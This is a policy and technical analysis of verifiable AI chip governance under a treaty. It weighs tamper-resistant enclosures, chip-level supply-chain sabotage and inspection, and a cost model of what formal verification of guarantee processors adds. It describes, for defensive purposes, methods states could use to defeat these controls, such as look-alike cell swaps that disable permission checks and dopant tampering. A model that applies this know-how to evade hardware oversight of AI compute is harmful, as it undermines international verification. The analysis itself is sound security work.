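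The replacements were still awaiting validation under FIPS 140-3 on November 30, 2026, when NIST's *Modules In Process List* included two versions of the IBM 4770 and Utimaco's CSe. Utimaco designed the CSe to meet the physical requirements of Level 4, according to the company's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. The NIST list doesn't give the level each manufacturer is seeking, so it doesn't show which of these products will be rated Level 4, the top level. An expired certificate doesn't make a device weaker, but even before the change, few products would have met a treaty requirement for a current Level 4 certificate.

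A Level 4 rating also doesn't show that a device resists every kind of attack. FIPS 140-2 had a category called "mitigation of other attacks" for those the standard had no tests for, such as inferring a key from a device's power use. The IBM 4770's certificate marks this category as not applicable. The device may well have such defences, but the rating isn't evidence that it does.

More importantly for a treaty, the rating shows only that a laboratory found the device met a list of requirements. The laboratory doesn't estimate how much a determined state would have to spend to break into the first device, or how much less it would have to spend on the second.

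### The cost of the next device

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can likely compromise the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. This goes beyond the public literature, which suggests that doing so is very difficult. They don't cite a test that would confirm their judgement, and intelligence services don't publish their successes. They also mention rumours of American government projects with better defences than anything on sale.

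The cost of opening each device's enclosure is unknown, and it matters more than any other number in the dispute about formal verification, unless a state needs to open only one device. Suppose a state wants to free 100,000 chips from their controls, and finding a firmware flaw that frees them would cost at least $50 million. If opening an enclosure costs $100 per chip, opening them all costs $10 million, and proving the firmware correct adds no assurance. If it costs $10,000 per chip, opening them all costs $1 billion, and the proof makes cheating 20 times as expensive. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the value of proof because they assume different costs for opening the enclosure.

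The cost per device also depends on how often the attack fails, because a failed attempt on a tamper-responsive enclosure ruins the chip. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a ruined chip was worth v, then

cost per freed chip = (c + (1 − s) × v) ÷ s

Suppose a chip is worth $30,000, each attempt to free it from its enclosure costs $5,000, and a failed attempt destroys it. If nine attempts in ten succeed, each freed chip costs the state about $8,900, including the value of the chips destroyed. If only half succeed, each one costs $40,000, and the state would do better to buy chips on the black market if it could. Practice on copies is therefore very valuable to an attacker, and an enclosure that destroys the chip can be worth having even if a state sometimes gets past it.

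A state may be limited more by specialist labor than by money. If a specialist needed 40 hours to defeat each device's enclosure, 100,000 devices would take about 2,000 person-years. A state with 200 such specialists would need ten years, and the chips would be obsolete by then.

The cost of attacking the first device does not predict the cost of attacking the thousandth. For the Los Alamos seals, the cost of supplies fell by a factor of about 100 after the first attack on a design. Enclosures with active sensors may behave quite differently, but an attack that cost $10 million to develop could still be cheap to repeat.

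### Getting the heat out

The devices with the highest ratings are small. The IBM 4770 is a plug-in card, and a standard slot supplies such a card with at most 75 watts. One of Nvidia's B200 chips produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025), and an enclosure would have to let all of that heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

One option is to put the barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

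difference = (power ÷ area) × (thickness ÷ conductivity)

The B200's silicon has a surface of roughly 16 square centimetres. Ordinary epoxy conducts about 0.3 watts per metre per degree, so for 1,200 watts to flow evenly through a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick over that surface, one side would have to be about 250 degrees Celsius hotter than the other. The chip would fail long before the difference got that large. A filler that conducted heat about 17 times as well would reduce the difference to 15 degrees, which is tolerable but still uses some of the cooling system's margin. The engineers would also have to run a sensing mesh through the filler.

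The other option is to enclose the cooling plate along with the chip. With air cooling, the air has to pass through the enclosure's walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending it through metal-coated foam, which has no straight path through it, and using radio waves to check that the foam has kept its original shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar porous barrier, or the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. This closed-loop design needs the fewest openings, but if the inner loop leaks or its pump fails, someone has to open the enclosure to repair it.

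Heat probably also makes attacks harder for the sensors to detect. An AI chip can go from idle to full power and back many times a day, changing its temperature and supply voltage. The sensors have to tolerate these changes and still detect an attack. Johnston observes that burglar alarms often go off when nothing is wrong. If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in 100 years, a fleet of 100,000 would still have about 1,000 a year. That would be a nuisance if each alarm erased a key, and would cost $30 million a year if each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip.

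### Repairs and the size of the box

At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 a day.

Only some of these interruptions would require opening an enclosure. If hardware caused the same share of them as Meta reported for its unexpected interruptions, there would be about 42 hardware faults a day. Some hardware faults go away after a restart, and others are in cables, switches or power supplies that a small enclosure would leave outside. If one interruption in five required opening an enclosure, there would be about 11 openings a day, or 3,900 a year. The table shows what this would mean for enclosures of different sizes, assuming four chips in a tray and 72 in a rack, as in Nvidia's NVL72.

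| Enclosure around | Number of enclosures | Average time between openings of each one | Chips exposed at each opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | 25 years | 1 |
| One tray | 25,000 | 6 years | 4 |
| One rack | About 1,400 | 4 months | 72 |

A chip-sized enclosure would usually stay closed for the chip's whole working life. The owner could discard the unit when it failed, and inspectors could treat any opened enclosure as a violation. If owners had to discard failed trays instead of opening them, they would lose about 16 percent of the fleet each year, mostly working chips. The same rule would be impossible for racks, because the owner would have to discard nearly three times as many chips a year as it had. The table also understates how often racks would need opening, since a rack-sized enclosure would contain many of the cables and power supplies that a chip-sized one leaves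 outside.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few chips fail. At the rate in the table, a rack would lose about 14 of its 72 chips in five years, so spares would add roughly a fifth to the cost of the chips. Their rough guide is that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent only with high-level support. Spares also suit some networks better than others. An NVL72 connects its chips through central switches and can work around a failed chip fairly easily, but in the grid that Google uses for its own AI chips, a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

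These results depend heavily on the guess that one interruption in five requires opening the rack. If only one in 20 did, a rack would stay closed for about 17 months on average and would need three or four spares to last five years. Data centre operators have the repair records to replace this guess with a real figure.

If sealed units are too valuable to throw away, inspectors could supervise repairs and reseal the enclosures. At 11 repairs a day, that would be a permanent job for a small team. It would also give the state a legitimate reason to have open enclosures on its premises every day, so the inspectors would have to watch each repair from start to finish.

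Small enclosures are better for repairs, and an attacker has to open more of them. A state that wanted all 100,000 chips would have to open 100,000 chip-sized enclosures but only about 1,400 racks. A larger enclosure also has more surface where an attacker might find a weak spot. Petrie and Aarne add that manufacturers could seal a single chip early in the supply chain, and that an attacker would need advanced laboratory equipment to alter the circuits inside.

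Large enclosures are faster to develop because a box for a standard server rack could hold many kinds of AI chip, whereas a chip-sized enclosure has to fit closely around one product. Petrie and Aarne's extreme example treats the whole data centre as the enclosure, which is close to Cankaya's proposal to use guards and cameras.

A large enclosure also leaves less data to encrypt, because the guarantee processor has to protect only what crosses the boundary. Petrie and Aarne give rough estimates for Nvidia's H100, an older chip:

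- If the boundary runs between the processor and its own memory, encrypting the traffic takes about 11 percent of the chip's computing power.
- If the memory is inside and the fast links to neighbouring chips cross the boundary, it takes about 3 percent.
- If those links are inside too and only traffic to the wider network crosses, it takes about 0.5 percent.

Dedicated encryption circuits could do the work more efficiently, but the differences between the three boundaries would remain.

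Petrie and Aarne favour combining a small enclosure around the chip with a larger one around that, which would make it harder to bring tools close to the chip. The outer enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that technicians could open it for repairs while an inspector watched. The inner one could be tamper-responsive and never need to be opened. An honest repair would then put no keys at risk, provided that the parts most likely to fail were between the two enclosures.

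### Enclosures for AI servers

Work on such enclosures has begun, but there is little public evidence of how strong they are. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem. One company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, and that one of its purposes is to protect on-chip governance mechanisms. The advertisement includes no test results to support the strong claim about preventing modifications.

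Tamper-evident enclosures have limits when an adversary has unlimited time to study and alter the hardware, according to the abstract of a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. The abstract cites flexHEG as a case where this matters.

No red team appears to have published the results of attacking an enclosure around a working AI server. In the most useful test, testers would give skilled attackers several dozen identical units and record the time and money spent and the chips ruined on each one. They could publish those figures without revealing how the attacks worked. The figures for the last few units would be the best available estimate of the resources needed per device, but only an upper limit, because a state might find a more efficient method.

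## Whether the manufactured chip matches the proved design

A secure enclosure protects whatever chip is sealed inside it, so if a state altered the guarantee processor beforehand, inspectors would later find every seal intact. The proof would still be valid for the design file, but that file would not match the chip in the data centre.

A change to a factory's masks could put the same hidden weakness in every processor it makes and so allow a fleet-wide attack, as a firmware flaw does. The weakness would be harder to repair than a firmware flaw, because no update can rewrite a circuit. Baker and colleagues list only three remedies for a hardware flaw: revoking keys, giving up the vulnerable chips, or checking compliance in some other way.

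### Three gaps between the proof and the device

Engineers describe a processor's logic in a hardware description language, and proofs of correctness usually apply to this description. Software turns it into a netlist, a list of small standard circuits, called cells, and the connections between them. More software arranges the cells and wires into a layout. The factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils used to print patterns on silicon. The finished chips then go through testing, packaging and assembly before installation.

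| Gap | What a state could do | What would give it the chance | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From proved design to masks | Change the layout file, or corrupt the software that produces it | A designer, a hacked file server or one factory employee | Repeat the conversion, or work backwards from the layout |
| From masks to finished chip | Use different masks, or change how the transistors work | Hosting the factory | Images of randomly chosen chips, and monitoring of the factory |
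| From finished chip to installed chip | Swap good chips for altered ones, or copy their keys | Control of testing, assembly or delivery | Registries, sealed packaging and random allocation |

A state that supplies the AI chip or the circuit board can take the simpler route of leaving the guarantee processor exactly as designed and sending the important data around it. Baker and colleagues warn that a security processor could be a decoy, so inspectors also have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it.

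### From the proof to the masks

One way to check a layout is to run the design software again and see whether it produces the same file. Baker and colleagues point out that the software may give a different result each time, because it makes random choices to run faster, and that running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small guarantee processor would need far less computing power, and its designers could insist on settings that always give the same result. But if somebody had corrupted the software, running it again would reproduce the corruption.

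The other way is to work backwards from the layout to the circuit, using methods that the chip industry developed for analysing failures and for lawsuits over copied designs. Each state could then use its own software to prove that the recovered circuit computes the same function as the proved design. This is a well-established use of formal verification, and nobody would have to trust the original design software. Inspectors would still have to look for analogue additions, which affect the circuit electrically but don't appear in a netlist.

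The processor's first startup program needs the same check, because the factory often writes it permanently into the chip. Normally a device reports a hash of its own firmware, but a malicious startup program could report the hash of the genuine version. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning the memory that holds this program.

### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

Even if the layout file is correct, the factory might make a chip that doesn't match it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the guarantee processor's published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of comparison on four chips made with progressively finer manufacturing processes.

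*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test on existing chips, which the researchers couldn't alter. One researcher instead made ten changes to each chip's layout file, so that the file no longer quite matched the chip. The people searching for the changes didn't know what or where they were. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the file.

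| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The false alarms are manageable, since a person can recheck a few hundred cells. The three misses are more worrying. In each, one working cell had replaced another. The researchers hoped that a cleaner room, a better microscope and improved software would catch such changes. On the 28-nanometre chip, a hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

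The images also show only the cells, so a change confined to the wiring above them would escape this method.

### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out whether image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses. They combined images of 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their method found all 40 changes.

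However, the 2023 researchers chose their replacements at random, and a saboteur would choose more carefully. In the 28-nanometre library, the catalogue of cells available to designers, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have matching patterns of vias, so better microscopes alone would not tell them apart. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres was nearly identical. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

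To show what a saboteur could do, the researchers prepared layouts of OpenTitan's Ibex core and swapped two cells in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre version. The circuit that checks programs' permissions then approved every request, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the startup checks. A proof that Ibex keeps programs apart would not apply to such a chip. The researchers did not manufacture the altered design, and a simple test in which a program attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. A backdoor activated by a secret trigger would be harder to detect in tests but would require many more altered cells.

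Dorschel and colleagues remedied this by setting the design software to avoid the nine types of cell in the five 28-nanometre pairs. This worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05 percent. A factory could still insert one of those cells, but that cell would no longer look like the one it replaced.

This defence works against a saboteur who can only swap one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues chose that limit because they think no practical defence exists against a factory that can change anything. One known technique alters the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor behaves, without changing any visible shape. A state might use it to make the processor's random number generator predictable and then work out the processor's private key. Special microscopy can reveal some dopant changes, but the researchers expect that using it across a whole chip would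 be expensive and difficult.

### Finer processes and bigger chips

AI chips are made on much finer processes than the chips in these studies. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, is made on a process TSMC calls 4-nanometre. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as features shrink, although their evidence for this trend comes from only four libraries.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a 7-nanometre process in which 23 designers in four teams tried to make layouts hard to sabotage, while three experts tried to insert malicious circuits. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest took place before manufacture, so it provides some evidence that sabotage is possible at 7 nanometres but does not show whether a microscope would find it.

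The size of AI chips is also a serious obstacle. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need nearly seven years to photograph the lowest layer of an Nvidia B200. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by examining different layers on different copies of the chip and using many electron beams at once. Some mask-making machines already have 260,000 beams. However, this approach would require expensive equipment and destroy more chips.

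A separate guarantee processor avoids much of this difficulty. It can be small, and its designers can choose an older manufacturing process, which is available in more countries and produces chips that are easier to inspect. But those chips are slower, and it would be hard to fit half a percent of a Blackwell chip's computing power into a small area. Designers might therefore put the keys, logs and signatures on an older type of chip and do the heavier checking on a faster one.

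Petrie and Aarne see security benefits in building the guarantee processor into the AI chip instead. Its signals would be harder to tamper with, and nobody could divert AI chips before the processor was in place. But the processor would then have to be made with the same manufacturing process as the AI chip, which is the hardest to inspect.

### How many chips to destroy

These examinations destroy the chip, so inspectors have to judge the chips in use by examining others that will never be installed. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends a procedure called cut-and-choose, in which the maker hands over a whole batch before the other side chooses which chips to take apart.

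Suppose a state has altered 1 percent of the chips in a large batch, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If their examination detects every altered chip they sample, they have to destroy 299 chips, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses half of the altered chips they sample, they have to destroy 598.

Destroying 299 or even 598 cheap guarantee processors would cost little. If the processor were part of a $30,000 AI chip, the losses would be about $9 million for 299 chips or $18 million for 598. Microscope time is a tighter limit. At 36 hours for each chip of about one square millimetre, one microscope would need 15 months to examine 299 chips and two and a half years to examine 598.

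No sample is large enough to catch a state that uses a pair of cells the inspectors' method can't tell apart. The same is true of tampering that leaves no recognisable trace.

A state would need some planning to alter only 1 percent of the chips, because a mask prints the same pattern repeatedly. Changing every copy of the chip in that pattern would affect every chip made, and one successful examination would expose it. But a mask for a small chip usually carries many copies side by side, so the state could change one copy in a hundred. If inspectors recorded each chip's position on the mask, they could examine one chip from each position and find the change with 100 perfect examinations instead of 299.

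Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000 finished devices and using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. At that rate, the sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered device if the batch contains 1,000 of them, and a 0.1 percent chance if it contains only one.

X-ray imaging could eventually let inspectors examine a chip and then install it. According to Dorschel and colleagues, such methods currently either need a particle accelerator or cannot show enough detail.

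### Reprogrammable logic

Another approach is to make targeted sabotage harder by running the guarantee processor's logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of general-purpose logic blocks that users configure after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which blocks would later check signatures or hold the operation count. Petrie and Aarne add that users could rearrange the logic on the grid without changing its function, which would defeat many planted changes, and that the regular grid might be easier to inspect.

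If the device used an FPGA, the proof would apply to its configuration, which every state could read. But an FPGA also contains fixed circuits, including those that load the configuration, and a saboteur could target them. An FPGA is also slower than a dedicated chip of the same size. Cankaya notes that air-defence networks already use FPGAs with specially protected supply chains. That is encouraging, although a military buying from a supplier it trusts has an easier problem than two rivals sharing a device.

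### Three makers and a vote

Petrie and Aarne suggest a majority vote among guarantee processors from three manufacturers, which would also guard against sabotage at a factory. If a state has a 10 percent chance of secretly corrupting any one manufacturer, independently of the others, it has only a 2.8 percent chance of corrupting the two or more it would need to control the vote.

If the state makes one of the three processors itself, it has to corrupt only one of the other two manufacturers, and its chance of success rises to 19 percent. That is higher than if the device relied on a single outside manufacturer. Requiring all three processors to agree would reduce the chance to 1 percent, but any one manufacturer could then stop the AI chip from working by making its processor disagree.

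Aarne and Petrie's version for two rival blocs has the same weakness, since the device might lock whenever the two processors produce different outputs. The choice of voting rule therefore depends on whether states worry more about cheating or sabotage.

A circuit also has to compare the processors' answers. Aarne and Petrie say that both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around this circuit, and suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Certificates might not need the circuit, because each processor could sign them with its own key and the foreign government could count the signatures itself.

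Voting does not protect secrets. If all three processors handle a model's unencrypted weights, one corrupt processor can leak them whatever the other two do.

### A factory that rivals watch together

Aarne and Petrie would have rival states oversee production jointly. Their plan includes these measures:

- The manufacturing machines would make only the approved processor unless an international body authorised a change.
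- Each major bloc would keep a representative on site, supported by cameras and strict access controls.
- A separate organisation would test every processor, and chance would decide which testing facility received it.
- Outside security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.
- Intelligence agencies would try to sabotage production as an exercise and receive rewards if they succeeded.

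A saboteur would have to alter machines without the overseers noticing, steer the altered chips to a corrupt testing facility and then keep them out of the random sample. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version of these safeguards would probably make sabotage at the factory harder than attacking the device in some other way.

Some of these layers are weaker than they look. Dorschel and colleagues point out that ordinary tests are unlikely to set off a backdoor with a rare trigger, so testing at a second facility may add little. The states would also have to trust the computers that control the locks on the manufacturing machines. The overseers would mainly prevent conspicuous changes, such as an unexplained set of masks or a batch that leaves the building overnight.

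Petrie and colleagues accept that the first devices would come from factories that no rival had watched. States would rely on them temporarily, take some apart to compare them with the manufacturer's documents, and meanwhile move production to separate, closely monitored facilities.

### Getting the right chip into the data centre

A state that controls a warehouse or an assembly plant could replace a correctly made chip with an altered copy before it reaches its owner. Aarne and Petrie propose shipping devices in tamper-evident packaging and allocating them at random, so that a state that had corrupted one batch couldn't arrange to receive it.

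They would also keep a registry of every device and its owner, and inspectors would visit a random selection. If the registry includes each device's public key, a substitute without the matching private key will fail the first time it must sign something. This protection is lost if someone at the factory copied the private key. Baker and colleagues therefore treat creating keys as a separate problem whenever the designer or manufacturer is untrusted. The device could generate its own key in front of inspectors, but then its security would depend on its random number generator.

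The registry would also have to cover data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing machines, because a state with a secret factory could make AI chips without a guarantee processor. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder for a state to keep a working device by reporting it as broken.

### Whether inspection can earn trust

Aarne and Petrie think shared oversight could eventually make a jointly designed device trustworthy. Cankaya disagrees, writing in a draft that a state should never trust a chip it did not make and assemble at home, "even if inspected". Inspectors would have to show that nobody had made any harmful change, and Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear monitoring equipment that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

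Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Aarne and Petrie want sabotage at the factory to be harder than other ways of cheating, whereas Cankaya wants grounds for believing that the chip is clean. The first standard fits the idea of assurance better, since assurance depends on how hard the easiest successful violation is. Cankaya's system also relies on deterrence, through random inspections of optical parts. An inspector can see everything that matters in two fused strands of glass, but a state that sabotages a chip can choose a change it knows the inspectors' methods will miss.

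The evidence supports Aarne and Petrie in a fairly narrow case: a small processor from an older process, with no look-alike cells, made in a factory that the monitored state doesn't control. The state would then have to get a dopant change or something equally subtle past foreign staff. Cankaya's caution seems justified if the state hosts the factory, because the state then comes close to being the unrestricted saboteur against whom Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence. It also seems justified for the AI chips themselves, which are too large and have features too small to check in the same way.

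Cankaya's approach is also faster, because protecting a supply chain well enough to satisfy even one government's security agencies takes years, according to the draft.

### What the proof adds to the comparison

Inspectors need an exact reference to compare a chip with, and every chip has one in its layout file, whether or not its design was proved. If a chip matches an unproved design, the factory has built what the designers drew, including any mistake or backdoor they put there. If the states have proved the design and checked the steps from the proof to the layout, a match also means that the chip's logic has the property they proved.

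A proof could also help inspectors decide where to look, because it shows which parts of the circuit a property depends on, such as the signature check or the operation counter. Inspectors could reserve the slowest and most sensitive methods for those parts, since swapping a cell that doesn't influence the property can't break it. An added circuit could be anywhere on the chip, so the rest would still need a coarser search. Added cells are easier to find, though, and Puschner and colleagues found every one, even at 28 nanometres.

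## Calculating what formal verification contributes

A state that wants to defeat a guarantee processor can exploit a flaw in its software, attack the hardware physically or sabotage the supply chain. It needs only one of these to work and will normally pick the easiest, so the value of formally verifying the software depends on how hard the other two are.

### The cheapest route

Suppose the state wants to defeat N chips. Finding and using a software flaw costs S, and sabotaging the supply chain costs K. Neither depends on N, because one flaw or one altered mask can affect every chip. A physical attack costs P to develop, plus c for each chip. Assurance is then the cost of the cheapest route:

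assurance = min(S, P + cN, K)

Formal verification raises S, say from S₀ to S₁. If R is the cheaper of the two other routes, then

gain from proof = min(S₁, R) − min(S₀, R)

If R is below S₀, the gain is zero because the state wouldn't have attacked the software anyway. Otherwise, the gain grows with S₁ up to a maximum of R − S₀.

Security economists often use models like this. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), a rational attacker takes the easiest path through a network to something valuable, and the best defence makes that path as difficult as possible. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected, when British banks replaced signatures with PINs. But criminals kept copying British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud committed without presenting a card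 rose much more than the banks had forecast.

Splitting the physical attack into P and c also has a precedent in security certification. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores an attack in two parts. Identification is the effort of working out the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another card by following written instructions. More than a month's work earns 5 points in identification and 8 in exploitation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* makes the same split for "security boxes", which are closer than smartcards to an AI chip's enclosure. In both documents the final score adds the two parts together once, so a treaty's negotiators would need the separate figures to estimate what 100,000 attacks would cost.

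Seals are a rare case where somebody has measured both parts. At the average rates the Los Alamos team measured, defeating 100,000 seals would take about $62,000 in supplies and 2,300 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. The true cost and time may be higher, because *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team confirmed only 7 percent of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests and judged another 34 percent successful from its own experience. But even at 1,000 times the measured cost, the supplies would come to only $62 million.

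### An example with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real costs for a guarantee processor, and the cost of opening each enclosure is especially uncertain. The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the routes interact. They are in millions of dollars, except for the costs per chip.

| Route | Cost without protection | Protection | Cost with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 20 | Formal verification | 1,000 |
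| Physical attack | 10, plus $100 a chip | Secure enclosure | 50, plus $5,000 a chip |
| Supply-chain sabotage | 30 | Control of production and delivery | 400 |

For 100,000 chips, the physical attack costs 20 without an enclosure and 550 with one. There are eight possible combinations of measures.

| Measures in place | Software | Physical | Supply chain | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
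| Proof | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Enclosure | 20 | 550 | 30 | 20 |
| Supply-chain control | 20 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Proof and enclosure | 1,000 | 550 | 30 | 30 |
| Proof and supply-chain control | 1,000 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Enclosure and supply-chain control | 20 | 550 | 400 | 20 |
| All three | 1,000 | 550 | 400 | 400 |

None of the three measures (proof, enclosure and supply-chain control) raises assurance by itself. Proof makes the software attack 50 times as expensive, but the state can instead open all the chips for $20 million, the same amount it would have spent on a software flaw. With all three measures, assurance rises to 400. Removing the proof or the enclosure lowers it to 20, and removing supply-chain control lowers it to 30.

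A government that bought one measure at a time, and required each to raise assurance before paying for the next, would therefore never buy a second.

The proof in the example is also stronger than it needs to be. Once a software attack costs 400, raising its cost to 1,000 adds nothing, so a less complete proof combined with careful testing might do just as well. But S is the cost of exploiting the cheapest flaw anywhere in the software. If the designers prove the core functions correct but leave a message parser that an attacker could exploit for 50, S is 50.

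### Why proof has no fixed share

Removing or adding one measure at a time doesn't show what percentage of the device's security comes from formal verification. Assurance falls by 380 when formal verification is removed from the full set, by 380 when the enclosure is removed, and by 370 when supply-chain control is removed. These drops add up to 1,130, although the three measures together raised assurance by only 380. Adding any one of them to an unprotected device doesn't raise assurance at all.

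The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this problem by averaging over every order in which the measures could be added. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) uses it to divide security costs among parties whose risks depend on one another. The same method can divide the gain of 380 among the three measures.

| Order of arrival | Proof adds | Enclosure adds | Supply-chain control adds |
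|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, enclosure, control | 0 | 10 | 370 |
| Proof, control, enclosure | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| Enclosure, proof, control | 10 | 0 | 370 |
| Enclosure, control, proof | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Control, proof, enclosure | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| Control, enclosure, proof | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 128 | 128 | 123 |
| Share of the gain | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The shares now add up, but they are nearly equal only because the example needs all three measures. Suppose attacking the unproved software would have cost 200 instead of 20. The finished device would have the same proof and be just as secure, but proof's share would fall to 18 percent.

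Proof's share of the gain can also stay the same while the amount it contributes changes. If a state could open each enclosure for $500 instead of $5,000, proof would account for 35 percent of the gain. But the total gain would be only 80, so proof's contribution would fall from 128 to 28.

A useful measure of what formal verification contributes is how much assurance a particular device would lose without its proof, given its other protections. This depends heavily on how many chips the state has to defeat.

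### From one chip to a whole fleet

If the state needs only one chip, the physical attack costs about 10 without an enclosure and about 50 with one. All three measures together give an assurance of 50, because physical attack is the cheapest route. Without the proof, assurance would be 20, so the proof adds 30.

| Chips to defeat | Assurance without proof | Assurance with proof | Cheapest route with proof |
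|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | Physical attack |
| 1,000 | 20 | 55 | Physical attack |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 | Physical attack |
| 70,000 | 20 | 400 | Physical attack or supply chain |
| 100,000 | 20 | 400 | Supply chain |

The argument that physical attack sets the limit is therefore correct for the smaller numbers in this table, but the limit rises with the number of chips. For one chip, a proof does not need to make a software attack cost more than 50.

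Proof can even reduce security when only one chip matters, because rechecking the proof requires a published design, which may help the owner prepare a physical attack. If publication halved the cost of developing that attack, from 50 to 25, assurance for one chip would also fall from 50 to 25, and proof would add only 5. If publication cut the cost to 15, the device would be safer with a secret, unproved design. For 100,000 chips, publication would make no difference in either case, because most of the cost comes from opening the enclosures.

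Petrie and Aarne consider a device secure enough if the cost of getting around it outweighs the benefit for most actors in most circumstances. By that test, formal verification changes a state's decision only if the benefit is more than the cost of getting around the device without verification and less than the cost with it. For one chip, that range is $20 million to $50 million. If a model's weights are worth $1 billion to the state, it will steal them with or without verification.

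For 100,000 chips the range is wider, from $20 million to $400 million. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $3 billion, so a state that had bought them might still consider $400 million a reasonable price for removing the controls. The delay could matter more to such a state than the money, and negotiators could do the same calculation using months of delay instead of dollars.

### What this means for each use

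The table below applies these figures to the device's three uses.

| Use | Likely adversary | Chips to defeat | Assurance without proof | Assurance with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove past conduct, every chip signs | Covert | 100,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Prove past conduct, one chip signs for the cluster | Covert | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Restrict future use | Overt | 100,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Keep weights secret | Covert or overt | 1 | 20 | 50 |

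Requiring every chip to sign its own records raises assurance by 350 without strengthening any component. Sharing a master key across all the devices has the opposite effect. ENISA's smartcard guidance gives no points for exploitation if the first attack reveals such a key, since later attackers can use it. In the model, c then falls to zero, and assurance for the whole fleet drops from 400 to 50.

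Rules about how people use or adapt a finished model fall between these cases. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few compromised chips would be enough to break such rules, though breaking them on a large scale would take more. Formal verification therefore adds little against small violations and more against larger ones.

When the device restricts future use, the value of proof depends on when the state decides to leave the treaty. A state can sabotage the supply chain only before the chips reach its data centres, while it is still pretending to comply. If it decides to leave five years later and has planted nothing, it can no longer use that route. The cheapest remaining route is then the physical attack at 550, so proof adds 530.

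These calculations assume an enclosure that makes each chip expensive to open. If the enclosure only records tampering, a state that doesn't hide its violations can ignore the evidence and free the whole fleet from the controls at a cost of 20, so formal verification adds nothing.

### Proof and inspection

A covert state also has to consider what would happen if somebody caught it. Its cost for each route is therefore

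money spent + chance of detection × penalty

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the penalty is equivalent to $2 billion. Suppose also that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting a physical attack on the fleet, a 20 percent chance of detecting supply chain sabotage, and no chance of detecting a software attack, which may leave nothing for a seal inspector to find.

| With an enclosure and supply-chain control | No proof | Proof |
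|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 20 | 400 |
| Inspection | 20 | 800 |

Inspection adds nothing without proof, because the state attacks the software. With proof, the state has to choose among a software attack at 1,000, a physical attack at 1,550 and sabotage at 800, and inspection doubles assurance. Proof and inspection make each other more valuable because proof pushes the state towards attacks that inspectors can see.

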